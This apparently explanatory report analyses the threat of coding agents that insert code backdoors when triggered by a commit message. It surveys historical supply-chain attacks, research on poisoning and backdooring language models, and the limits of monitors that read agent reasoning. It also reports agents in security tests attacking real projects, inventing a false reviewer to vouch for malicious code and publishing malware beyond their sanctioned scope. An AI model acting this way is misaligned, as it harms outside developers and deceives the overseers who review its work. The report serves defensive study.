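# Coding agents that insert a backdoor when they read a trigger string in a commit message: the threat and how to detect it

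## What is the threat, and which conditions does it need?

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop to read a software project, edit its files, run commands and submit changes. Companies use such agents to maintain software that other people depend on. In the hypothetical threat, an agent with wide permissions works correctly for months, then reads a particular string in a commit message (the note that accompanies a code change) and adds a backdoor, or hidden way in, to the code it maintains. Nobody has publicly documented a complete case, but each step is concrete enough to examine.

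### The agent and the code it maintains

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of one current coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action, and verifies the result. When told to fix failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each result feeds into the next step, and a single task can take dozens of steps.

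The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. The harness supplies the tools and credentials, loads the agent's memory, and applies the rules on which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code gives the model access to the project's files, to any command that the user could run at the terminal, and to the recent history of changes. Each session starts without the earlier conversation, but the harness loads any standing instructions the user has written and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) of the notes the agent keeps for itself. A harmful instruction could be stored in this persistent state or in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

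How much of a coding agent's work a person sees depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default in the terminal, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky instead of asking the user. An agent counts as privileged if it has consequential permissions, such as merging code, changing build settings or using deployment credentials.

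The repository stores the project's files and each file's revision history. GitHub defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. Git, the program that keeps the history, gives every commit a unique identifier and records who made it and when. Each commit also has a commit message, a short text in which the author describes the change. The message isn't part of the program that customers run, but people and agents read it to find out what happened to the code.

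A contributor usually proposes a change by opening a pull request, which other people can discuss, approve or reject before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. A repository's administrators can also protect the main version so that GitHub blocks a merge until required tests have passed and required reviewers have approved.

After the merge, the code enters the delivery pipeline, the automated steps that test, build, sign and release it. NIST, the US standards agency, puts control gates between the stages of its reference model, and a change that fails a gate goes back for repair. The build stage also produces provenance, a signed record of where the finished software came from and how the pipeline built it. A valid signature shows a customer that the release came from the company's own build system, but not that the source code was free of malicious code. NIST adds that automated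 controls should support a person's decision to release and not replace it, which a company that releases every week can easily neglect.

### Two meanings of "backdoor"

Security specialists use the word for two different things, and the threat contains both.

In the older sense, which concerns programs, a backdoor is an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system (NIST glossary). *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) defines a backdoor in source code more fully, as hidden functionality that lets people who know about it gain elevated privileges or unauthorized access by supplying a secret input. Its example is a doctored release of the file-transfer server vsFTPd, which opened a remote shell with full administrator's rights to anyone who entered a certain username. This kind of backdoor can be called a "code backdoor".

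The newer meaning is the model backdoor. NIST defines it under *trojan*, a term it treats as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", as a malicious, hard-to-detect modification to a model that changes what the model does when an attacker sends a signal. This signal, or trigger, has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would disrupt the model's ordinary work and make its users suspicious. "Hidden rule" is a wider term for any conditional behavior that stays inactive until a certain input appears, whether it is stored in the model's weights or in the agent's persistent state.

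The attack has two hidden parts, each with its own trigger. The string in the commit message activates a hidden rule in the agent, which makes it insert a backdoor into the product's code, and a different input later opens that backdoor. The rule has to work only once, inside the company. The backdoor then ships with every copy of the software and remains there even if the company deletes the agent immediately afterward. The two parts require separate searches, one of the model for the rule and one of the product's source code for the backdoor, because neither search can find both.

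### The scenario at one company

Ostrel is an invented company of sixty people that sells payroll software to about four hundred employers.

On 11 January 2027 Ostrel installs a coding agent, not knowing that it carries a hidden rule. At first the agent is only allowed to open pull requests, and an engineer reads every one. By the end of March the engineers have merged 140 of them. The code is good, and the reviews have become shorter.

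In April the company stops requiring approval for each command the agent runs. In June it lets the agent merge its own changes whenever the tests pass. In July, with two engineers on leave, it gives the agent a credential for the release system and permission to edit build settings. Each decision is reasonable given the agent's record so far.

On 14 September, someone adds a commit to the repository. The change is small and harmless, and the commit message describes it accurately but also contains the trigger string. Two people glance at the commit and move on.

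The next morning an engineer asks the agent to fix a login error. The agent reads the recent commit history, as it has before hundreds of other tasks, and the rule activates. It fixes the error correctly, but in the same commit it adds code that gives access to anyone who knows a secret input. The tests pass because none of them tries that input, and the agent merges the change.

On 22 September the pipeline builds, signs and releases the new version, and customers install it over the following week. The agent goes back to ordinary work and does it well.

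The message of 14 September contains Ostrel's string but no instruction, so an agent without the hidden rule would ignore it. This differs from prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as hostile instructions in a file, web page or tool result that are meant to redirect the agent. Injected text includes the harmful instruction, so it may work on an agent that nobody has tampered with.

Dave Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has published a related scenario with a much broader trigger. In it, foreign operatives poison the training data of a leading coding agent, which then plants subtle bugs wherever it detects signs of American software. The developer finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code. Banerjee doubts that this version would work, because such a broad trigger would fire so often that somebody would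 plausibly notice it in testing before release. An obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the phrase. Banerjee is therefore more worried about attackers who plant such a phrase in codebases they have already penetrated. Ostrel's case is of this narrower sort, so the attacker needs a way to get one company's agent to read a chosen piece of text.

### Six conditions

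*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) breaks a scenario of this kind into its necessary conditions. Its example is more destructive than Ostrel's. An organization uses the same agent for coding and operations, and the agent behaves normally for months until a routine-looking email activates a rule to delete every repository and backup within reach. The person who sends the email need not be the person who planted the rule. The core of the analysis also applies to a single agent and a single code backdoor, provided that "harm" means lasting access to customers' systems instead of mass deletion.

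| Condition | What it requires | At Ostrel |
|---|---|---|
| I | A hidden rule exists | The agent carries one on the day of installation |
| D | The rule survives, inactive, until someone needs it | It lasts through eight months of tasks and fresh sessions |
| T | A trigger reaches the agent and activates the rule | The agent reads the message of 14 September |
| A | The agent has effective authority to act | It can edit code and merge the result unaided |
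| W | A valuable target lies within that authority | The login code goes to four hundred employers |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the harm | Nobody finds the alteration before customers install it, or soon after |

The harm, H, needs all six together. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the argument fits on one line:

The threat is a coding agent that inserts a backdoor into a codebase when it reads a trigger string in a commit message. This can cause harm only if six conditions all hold. The behavior must have been implanted in the model, and it must have survived any later training. The trigger must appear in a commit message, and the agent must read that message. The agent must then write a working backdoor, and nobody must detect it before the code is deployed. A defender can therefore prevent the harm by blocking any one of these conditions.

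The threat exists only if every condition holds. If no trigger ever arrives, the rule can remain in the agent indefinitely without effect. If the agent has no authority, a trigger can still activate the rule, but the result is only a proposal. Matsuoka's example is a model in a plain chat window, with no tools or credentials. It may fully satisfy I, D and T, but it cannot change anything by itself.

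The last condition works a little differently from the others because good recovery does not undo the agent's first act. If Ostrel had found the alteration on 23 September, the backdoor would still have existed and some customers would still have installed it, but the company could have withdrawn the release and limited how long the damage lasted. Ostrel also cannot rely on the agent's own undo function for recovery. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse the edit, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

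Matsuoka declines to assign a probability to each condition and multiply them, partly because the available studies use incompatible scales and test environments. Multiplying them this way would also require the conditions to be independent, and the Ostrel story suggests they are not. In that story, the quiet months that satisfy D also persuade the company to grant A.

### Which conditions a defender can enforce

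Removing any one of the six conditions is enough to remove the threat, but Matsuoka finds the last three easier to remove dependably. To rule out I, D or T, a defender has to show that no hidden rule exists anywhere in the weights or the persistent state, or that no input will ever activate one. There are too many possible inputs to try, and some triggers may depend on a combination of circumstances that the test environment lacks. To remove A or W, a defender has to check whether a given identity may perform a given operation on a given target. Ordinary software can do this, and the result doesn't depend on why the model made the request. Even a model with a perfect backdoor cannot write to a file that the operating system has made read-only. Recovery is similar, because a protected backup stays intact whether or not anyone understands the rule.

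All this relies on the strong assumption that every route to the action passes through the check and that the check sits outside the agent. A list of permissions in the agent's instructions does not qualify, because the agent interprets the list and is itself under suspicion. Ostrel breaks the assumption in July when it lets the agent edit the build settings, because the agent can then alter some of the systems that check its work.

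A, W and U have a real advantage against this threat, but a smaller one than against the mass deletion in Matsuoka's example. A gate can simply refuse to let an agent delete every backup, because hardly any routine task requires that. But a coding agent's job is to change code, and a gate that lets it repair the login code also lets it do so badly or dishonestly. No permission system can distinguish these cases. Ostrel could enforce whether the agent may merge changes or only propose them, which directories it may touch, and whether it may change the pipeline. Somebody would still have to judge the content of each change, which is an open-ended question much like the search for the rule itself.

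The scenario remains hypothetical. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the complete sequence from dormant rule to large-scale destruction, although experiments and real incidents had demonstrated many of its parts. Matsuoka is firm that evidence for the parts is not evidence for the whole. If one laboratory shows that a rule can survive and another shows that a trigger can reach an agent, the combination is possible, but these results don't show that it has happened or that either step would succeed as often when joined to the other. Each of the six conditions can still be assessed on its own evidence, and a company that can reliably remove one does not have to settle the other five first.

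## Has anything like this happened?

No public case matches the whole Ostrel story, but several match large parts of it. The case closest in structure is about fifty years old and did not involve AI.

### A compiler that altered one program

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler he had tampered with. A compiler translates source code into the binary code that a machine runs. Thompson's compiler translated nearly everything correctly, but when it recognized the source code of the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted a second password as well as the user's own. Thompson knew that password, so he could log in as anyone.

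Anybody who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed such an alteration, and the lecture is famous for how Thompson hid it. The C compiler is written in C, so the old compiler builds the new one. A compiler's binary can therefore contain information that its source no longer does. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab character. A programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and builds the compiler once. The programmer can then replace the number with the character's symbol, because the binary already holds the number and passes it on to every compiler it builds. Thompson hid his backdoor in the same way. He added a second alteration that recognized the compiler's source and reinserted both alterations during each build. After that he could restore the clean source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

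Thompson also tried the altered compiler on colleagues. He induced another group at Bell Labs to copy it, and in time the login program on that group's system acquired the backdoor. The group then noticed that the compiler grew a little whenever it compiled itself, because a bug added one stray byte to a piece of text each time. Its engineers eventually broke the self-copying and ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson recalls that they never found out what had been wrong with the old one. The programmer Russ Cox pieced together this history in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). He also obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it on an emulated Unix machine. The code is 99 lines long, with a 20-line script, and its files date from June 1975.

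Five of the six conditions held. The compiler carried a hidden rule that survived every rebuild, a particular input activated that rule, and the compiler had full authority over a program that guarded the whole system. The last condition failed because of a mistake in the attack, and the altered compiler never left that one group.

Ostrel's case differs from Thompson's in two respects. The login program itself triggered Thompson's compiler, so an attacker didn't have to send a signal but also couldn't choose the moment. Ostrel's agent can work on the login code for months without adding a backdoor until the trigger message arrives. The second difference helps the defender. Thompson warned that no amount of source-level scrutiny would protect people from untrusted code, and for his compiler that was nearly true (a later technique, diverse double-compiling, can expose it). But a coding agent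 writes source code, so whatever Ostrel's agent adds to the login program is in the commit for anyone to read.

### Contributors who hid code

The XZ Utils case shows that a patient attacker can get far even in an open-source project. XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems use. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it, and did useful work for more than two years. Meanwhile, several other accounts with no history in software, probably false identities, pressed the project's overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan maintainer permissions.

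In February 2024 Jia Tan put a backdoor into version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, and it remained in version 5.6.1. It let the holder of one private key run commands on an affected machine through OpenSSH, the standard software for remote login. The malicious code sat inactive in two compressed files in the repository. A build script that extracted it was only in the packaged releases, so even a reviewer who read the whole repository would have missed a necessary piece.

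Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a development version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time and causing errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors went back to older versions within hours. By then, the compromised releases had reached the development versions of several major distributions, but few production systems.

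A person carried out this attack, so it needed no planted rule or trigger. Jia Tan could decide when to act. The attack still combined dormancy, authority and a valuable target, and these depended on one another much as they do at Ostrel, because two years of good contributions earned Jia Tan the permissions. The attacker had to spend those two years on a single project, whereas a popular coding agent with a hidden rule would gain trust at every company that installed it, all at once and with no extra work. That is the main reason to think the AI version could be worse. On the other hand, a person can change a plan that is going wrong, which a fixed rule cannot do, and Jia Tan's plan still failed because of slow logins.

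In March 2021, someone pushed two malicious commits to the PHP programming language project's own server under the names of two of its leading developers. The commit messages described the changes as typo fixes, but the code would have let outsiders run commands on web servers that used it. Other developers read the commits within hours and reversed them before any release. The attacker was able to change the code of a very widely used language but had made no attempt to earn trust, and ordinary review was enough to stop the attack.

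### Agents that attacked real software

Until the summer of 2026, the attackers in such cases were people. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, found that an agent it was testing had tried to get malicious code into a real project. The agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the tests consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

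In that effort, the agent opened a malicious pull request on a small open-source project unrelated to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had seen in its test environment's network records, so the agent wrongly inferred that infecting the project would give it control of a machine on the range. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent disputed this and used a second false identity to support its code. Demir, who did not know that both accounts belonged to an AI agent, began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request.

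AISI learned of all this through its general-purpose security monitoring, which on 28 July flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs it had also supplied instructions for the wrong range, which led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI is unsure how far the agent treated the people it dealt with as real, and cannot say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison, who read AISI's technical report,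 found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that setup (Willison 2026). He is surely right that an agent trained to break into systems will sometimes break into the wrong ones if it has an open network and no filters. But the missing network controls do less to explain why the agent invented a reviewer to vouch for its code, and AISI saw unsanctioned behavior even in some runs where the instructions were correct.

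Unlike in Ostrel's attack, the agent here had no planted rule or trigger and did not lie dormant. The timeline that Willison reproduces from the technical report covers about 34 hours. The agent also could not merge its own change and had to persuade someone who could. That requirement saved the project, and Ostrel drops it in June when it lets its agent merge unaided. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

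On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which Mythos 5 read a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model created a package with that name, put malicious code in it and published it, without needing anyone's approval, on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic's prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake.

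The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defenses removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. In this case, the malicious code shipped and ran because anyone can publish a new package on PyPI and many machines install new packages without a person looking at them.

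Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in September it called the behavior misaligned. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

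In the same assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. But a set of monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning for sabotage after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led them to treat it as simulated too. As far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 was not trying to fool a monitor. An agent with a hidden rule might write equally innocent reasons for its change to the login code, so a monitor that reads its reasoning might miss the backdoor.

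The OpenAI incident came even closer to a delivery pipeline, and its agent had the most authority of the three. Matsuoka reports that the agent, once inside Hugging Face, gained write access to some of the company's source code and opened a pull request to trigger automated build steps that would reveal more credentials. Security policies enforced by ordinary software on the build system blocked the attempt before any reviewer had to make a judgment, and investigators found that no altered software had been released to the public.

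### Tampering with the agents themselves

Nobody had interfered with the agent in any of these three incidents. Other attackers have targeted coding agents directly, which is relevant to whether a hidden rule could get into one.

In July 2025 an attacker used a credential with excessive permissions to add an instruction to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. The instruction was to delete local files and cloud resources. It came through a trusted distributor and potentially had wide authority, and by Amazon's account it failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error. Matsuoka calls this a near miss, which seems right because no safeguard blocked the deletion. In May 2026 criminals attacked about 323 JavaScript packages. The attack altered Claude Code's persistent settings files on infected machines so that the malware ran again at the start of every session.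 However, the model played no part, and the malware ran every time instead of waiting for a signal.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), on the news site anoni.net, describes two of the attacks that followed in the autumn. On 29 October, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, and remained there for about 11 hours. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. As soon as the extension loaded, the malicious code sent details of the machine to the attacker and tried to enable remote logins. The attempt to enable logins failed on most computers because it needed administrator rights. By 2 November, neither company had explained how the upload happened, though an Anthropic employee said that someone had misused access to Cursor's marketplace.

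The other attack relied on the agent following instructions in a file. Researchers at the security company Forever Security found the file, written to look like a project's engineering guidelines, in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to a tool server of the attacker's choosing and install a malicious package. The company's product blocked the package. When the researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware, Codex ran the program in more than 90 percent of attempts.

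These attackers could change what an agent loads, and in the Forever case they tried to make the change permanent. Their code and instructions were meant to act at once, which is one reason people found them so quickly. A dormant rule would not have helped someone who wanted credentials the same day, so we can learn little from ordinary crime about what a more patient attacker could do with the same access.

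### No complete case

| Case | Dormant hidden rule (I, D) | Trigger (T) | Authority over a valuable target (A, W) | What limited the harm (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler, 1975 | Yes, in the compiler's binary | Yes, the login program's source | Yes | A bug made the compiler grow |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | No, a person waited | None needed | Yes | A developer looked into slow logins |
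| PHP, 2021 | No | No | Yes | Developers read the commits |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | An instruction, but no dormancy | No | Yes | The attacker's syntax error |
| AISI test, 2026 | No | No | No, the agent could not merge | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal |
| Python package, 2026 | No | No | Yes | PyPI removed the package |
| Cursor extension, 2026 | No, the code ran on loading | No | Partly | Cursor withdrew it after 11 hours |

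Only the compiler's entries resemble Ostrel's in every column, and the compiler was a conventional program that its author released to one group of colleagues. The first two columns are nearly empty for AI agents. Matsuoka, whose review ended on 5 August 2026, also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Researchers made the confirmed examples in laboratories. No public report since then, up to early December 2026, appears to confirm a learned backdoor in a released model. The closest recent work is Microsoft's, published on 12 November. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code, but it does not report a victim.

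Under Matsuoka's grading of the evidence, a chain of events counts as a confirmed incident only if a single real case includes every event in it. Laboratory results therefore cannot fill the empty columns or justify calling the threat demonstrated.

Separate success rates for the six steps would not establish how often the whole attack works. Suppose experiments found that each step succeeds 80% of the time. If the steps were independent, the whole attack would succeed with a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If they were not, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if all the steps failed on the same attempts, and 0 if the failures were spread so that at least one step failed on every attempt. The range would be this wide even on the generous assumption that all six rates were measured on the same agent in the same setting.

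Past cases suggest that unexpected side effects might expose a backdoor even when it works as intended. Thompson's compiler and the XZ backdoor both did what their makers wanted, but the compiler was discovered because it grew by a few bytes, and the XZ backdoor because it wasted some processor time. Researchers testing any single step would probably not have measured these effects. An agent that adds a backdoor while fixing a login error may likewise make a change that is oddly large for the error, or slow down the tests. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because no one has published a trial of the entire sequence in a working company.

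### Cases that nobody found

The list of known cases is also limited to attacks that somebody noticed, several of them by luck. Freund was not looking for a backdoor when he found one. Thompson's colleagues removed his without learning what it was, and the story is well known largely because Thompson told it. Anthropic began its search only after another company's disclosure, and the two victims it could reach had not detected anything. That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for outside investigators. A much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no further incident of similar severity. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

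These organizations had transcripts to search and knew what to look for, but a company in Ostrel's position might have neither advantage. For its case to become public, someone would have to find the backdoor and recognize it as deliberate. A flaw in login code looks much like an ordinary programming mistake, and a company that took it for one would fix it and move on. Someone would also have to connect the commit with what the agent had read beforehand, which requires logs that many companies don't keep for long. Finally, the company would have to publish what it found, knowing that its customers trust it with their payrolls.

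How much we can infer from the absence of known cases depends on the probability, d, that an attack becomes public. If n independent attacks have happened, the chance that none has become public is (1 − d)ⁿ. For five attacks, this is about 3% if d is 50%, so the absence of public cases would be good evidence that there had not been five. If d is 5%, the chance is 77%, and the absence would be very weak evidence. Nobody has measured d for this kind of attack. Clumsy attacks, whose triggers fire often or whose backdoors break things, have a high d, so the lack of any public case is fairly strong evidence against them. It is much weaker evidence against a careful attack on a handful of companies.

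A real case may also be too recent to have come to light. Companies have only recently begun to let agents merge their own changes, and Ostrel's fictional agent waits eight months before it does anything wrong. A real agent installed in the spring of 2026 with the same delay would still have been working normally in the autumn.

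## How could a coding agent come to carry a hidden rule?

Ostrel's agent already had its hidden rule when the company installed it, but the story leaves out how the rule got there. It could be in the model's weights or in the agent's persistent state. Matsuoka names many people who could put it in one or the other: the original developer, anyone who later retrains or converts the model, the maintainer of an extension, an intruder in a download service, and an outsider who can only get text into the training data or the agent's memory. These people need very different kinds of access, and researchers have tested some of the routes much more closely than others.

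### Poisoned text on the web

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the collection, so an attacker needs no access to the developer. But the attacker has little control, because outsiders rarely know which pages a model will learn from, and any rule the model learns reaches all of its customers. The trigger therefore has to single out the victim, and a string found only in Ostrel's repository could do that.

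Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether a model learned a hidden rule depended on the number of poisoned documents in its training text and hardly at all on their percentage. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model is an impractical amount. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Models of every size learned the rule from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they had read more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

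In these main runs, the rule made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, which the team chose because it is easy to measure right after pretraining. In smaller experiments, they planted rules that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. These rules only change the text of a reply, whereas Ostrel's agent has to find the login code, alter it so that it still works, and pass the tests.

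A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could make a model take an action. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data that included the poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works at the command line. When the trigger appeared, the agents issued a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in the main experiments, about 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues.

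Success also depended on the trigger. The largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of the test requests when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, but for 10.5% when it was a rare string in material that accompanied an unrelated task, which is closer to Ostrel's commit message. A request counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so a single attempt would have worked less often. Ostrel's attacker would probably get several attempts, though, because the agent reads the recent commit history before each task and would see the message each time until newer commits displaced it.

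In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked for 1.4% of requests. But the success rate rose with model size in every configuration. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to train one.

The command was always the same piece of text, so the models only had to memorize it. The team did not test a case they call particularly concerning, in which poisoned web text makes a coding agent write hidden flaws suited to each codebase. This may be easier than it sounds, because a capable agent already knows how to write a backdoor and the planted rule might only have to switch that ability on. But later training usually teaches an agent to refuse such work, and the rule would have to override that refusal when the trigger appears. We can't tell which of these matters more until someone runs the experiment.

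### Poisoned examples for agents

After pretraining, a developer trains the model further for agent work, often on recordings of other agents completing tasks. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied three ways to plant a hidden rule in an agent at this stage. In one, an attacker supplies the developer with recordings in which an agent obeys the trigger. In another, the attacker publishes a base model that already carries the rule and waits for a developer to build on it.

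The least obvious way is to tamper with the websites and software tools that a developer uses to generate training data. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent working with these sites and tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a page or tool the teacher uses can hide an instruction there, without touching the training data directly. The teacher may obey the instruction, and the cheaper model then learns to do the same.

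The team tested all three on two standard benchmarks, neither of which involves programming. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to handle simulated customer requests for a shop or an airline, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. The hidden rule made the agent send a user's confidential information to an outside server. A small number of poisoned recordings made an agent leak the information in more than 80% of tasks when the trigger was present. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones, so a developer who checked only their performance would not have noticed the hidden rule.

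In the test of tampered websites and tools, the trigger was the hostile instruction itself, and agents without the poisoned training already obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The training raised these figures to 100% and about 92%. So a poisoned environment can make an agent much more susceptible to one particular prompt injection, but this test doesn't show whether it could also teach an agent to act on a string that contains no instruction.

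A developer who distrusts a base model can't count on removing a hidden rule by training the model further on clean examples. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with thousands of examples, and the agent still leaked information in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in every WebArena task, while its ordinary performance at first improved. They had poisoned these base models heavily, and a more lightly poisoned model might lose the rule sooner.

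Most of the safeguards failed too. The team used four guardrail models, which flag unsafe content, to screen the recordings that an attacker had poisoned directly. None caught more than 8% of these recordings. The one that caught the most also flagged about half of the harmless τ-Bench recordings, because it reacted to any personal details, such as addresses and card numbers. Another guardrail model caught 69% of the recordings poisoned through tampered websites, with no false alarms, but the team judged that the ones it missed would still have been enough to plant a rule.

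A method called Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity related to what fine-tuning changed, flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. The team then asked general-purpose models to judge each action as the agent took it. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms. On τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. According to the team, sending data to a server isn't malicious in itself, so the judge has to understand the task. Ostrel would have the same difficulty, since changing the login code is part of its agent's job.

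### An altered copy of an open model

Some developers publish their models' weights. An attacker can download one of these open-weight models, alter it and publish the copy under an attractive description. The attacker doesn't have to get anything past the developer, but somebody has to install the copy. Ostrel might well prefer an open-weight model, because its payroll code would then never leave its own machines.

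*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company AISLE in July 2026, describes a test that resembles Ostrel's case more than most. Mada, who works for AISLE, altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, working alone and spending about $30 on computing. The altered models repaired security flaws correctly in any project, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a harmless line that prints a message. The line appeared in every kernel fix and in none of the fixes for 328 other prompts, some of which concerned the kernels of other operating systems.

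The trigger here was a whole project, which the models recognized from file paths and coding style, rather than a string that an attacker could send at a chosen moment. Each test was a single request that included the flawed code, whereas Ostrel's agent works through long sessions and has to find the code itself. Most of the kernel prompts concerned files that Mada had kept out of the training, but there were only four such files. There were no false activations in 328 prompts, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, the marker would probably appear within a few hundred ordinary tasks.

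AISLE advertises its AI security platform in the same post, so it gains if readers find open models alarming. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, though the test is simple and the post gives its counts in full. The larger limitation is that a line that prints a message is much easier to add than a working backdoor.

A later experiment, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), used real harnesses and a text trigger. The team, which overlaps with Minnich and colleagues, altered two small open-weight models and ran them in Claude Code, Codex and an open-source harness called Pi. The trigger was in material the agent came across while working, as a commit message would be. In tests on five widely used open-source projects, the agents ran the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of attempts. Depending on the version, the command deleted the project's files, leaked what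 the user typed at the terminal, or opened the machine to remote control. Eleven of the twelve versions in the main comparison had no false activations, and the other had them in 5% of trials on average.

The rule also worked in harnesses not covered in training, though less reliably. The two models ran the command in 97% and 91% of attempts in Claude Code, but only 37% and 63% in Codex. Ordinary benchmarks did little to reveal the rule. The smaller altered model scored higher than the clean original on one test of agent skills and slightly lower on another, so a company comparing scores might have chosen the altered model.

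These agents ran a fixed command instead of writing a backdoor into code. Mada's models did change the code, but they reacted to a project. The two halves of Ostrel's rule, the text trigger and the code change, have therefore each worked in an altered open model, but neither test combined them. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 did combine a text trigger with vulnerable code, but in a model that answered prompts rather than an agent that maintained a repository.

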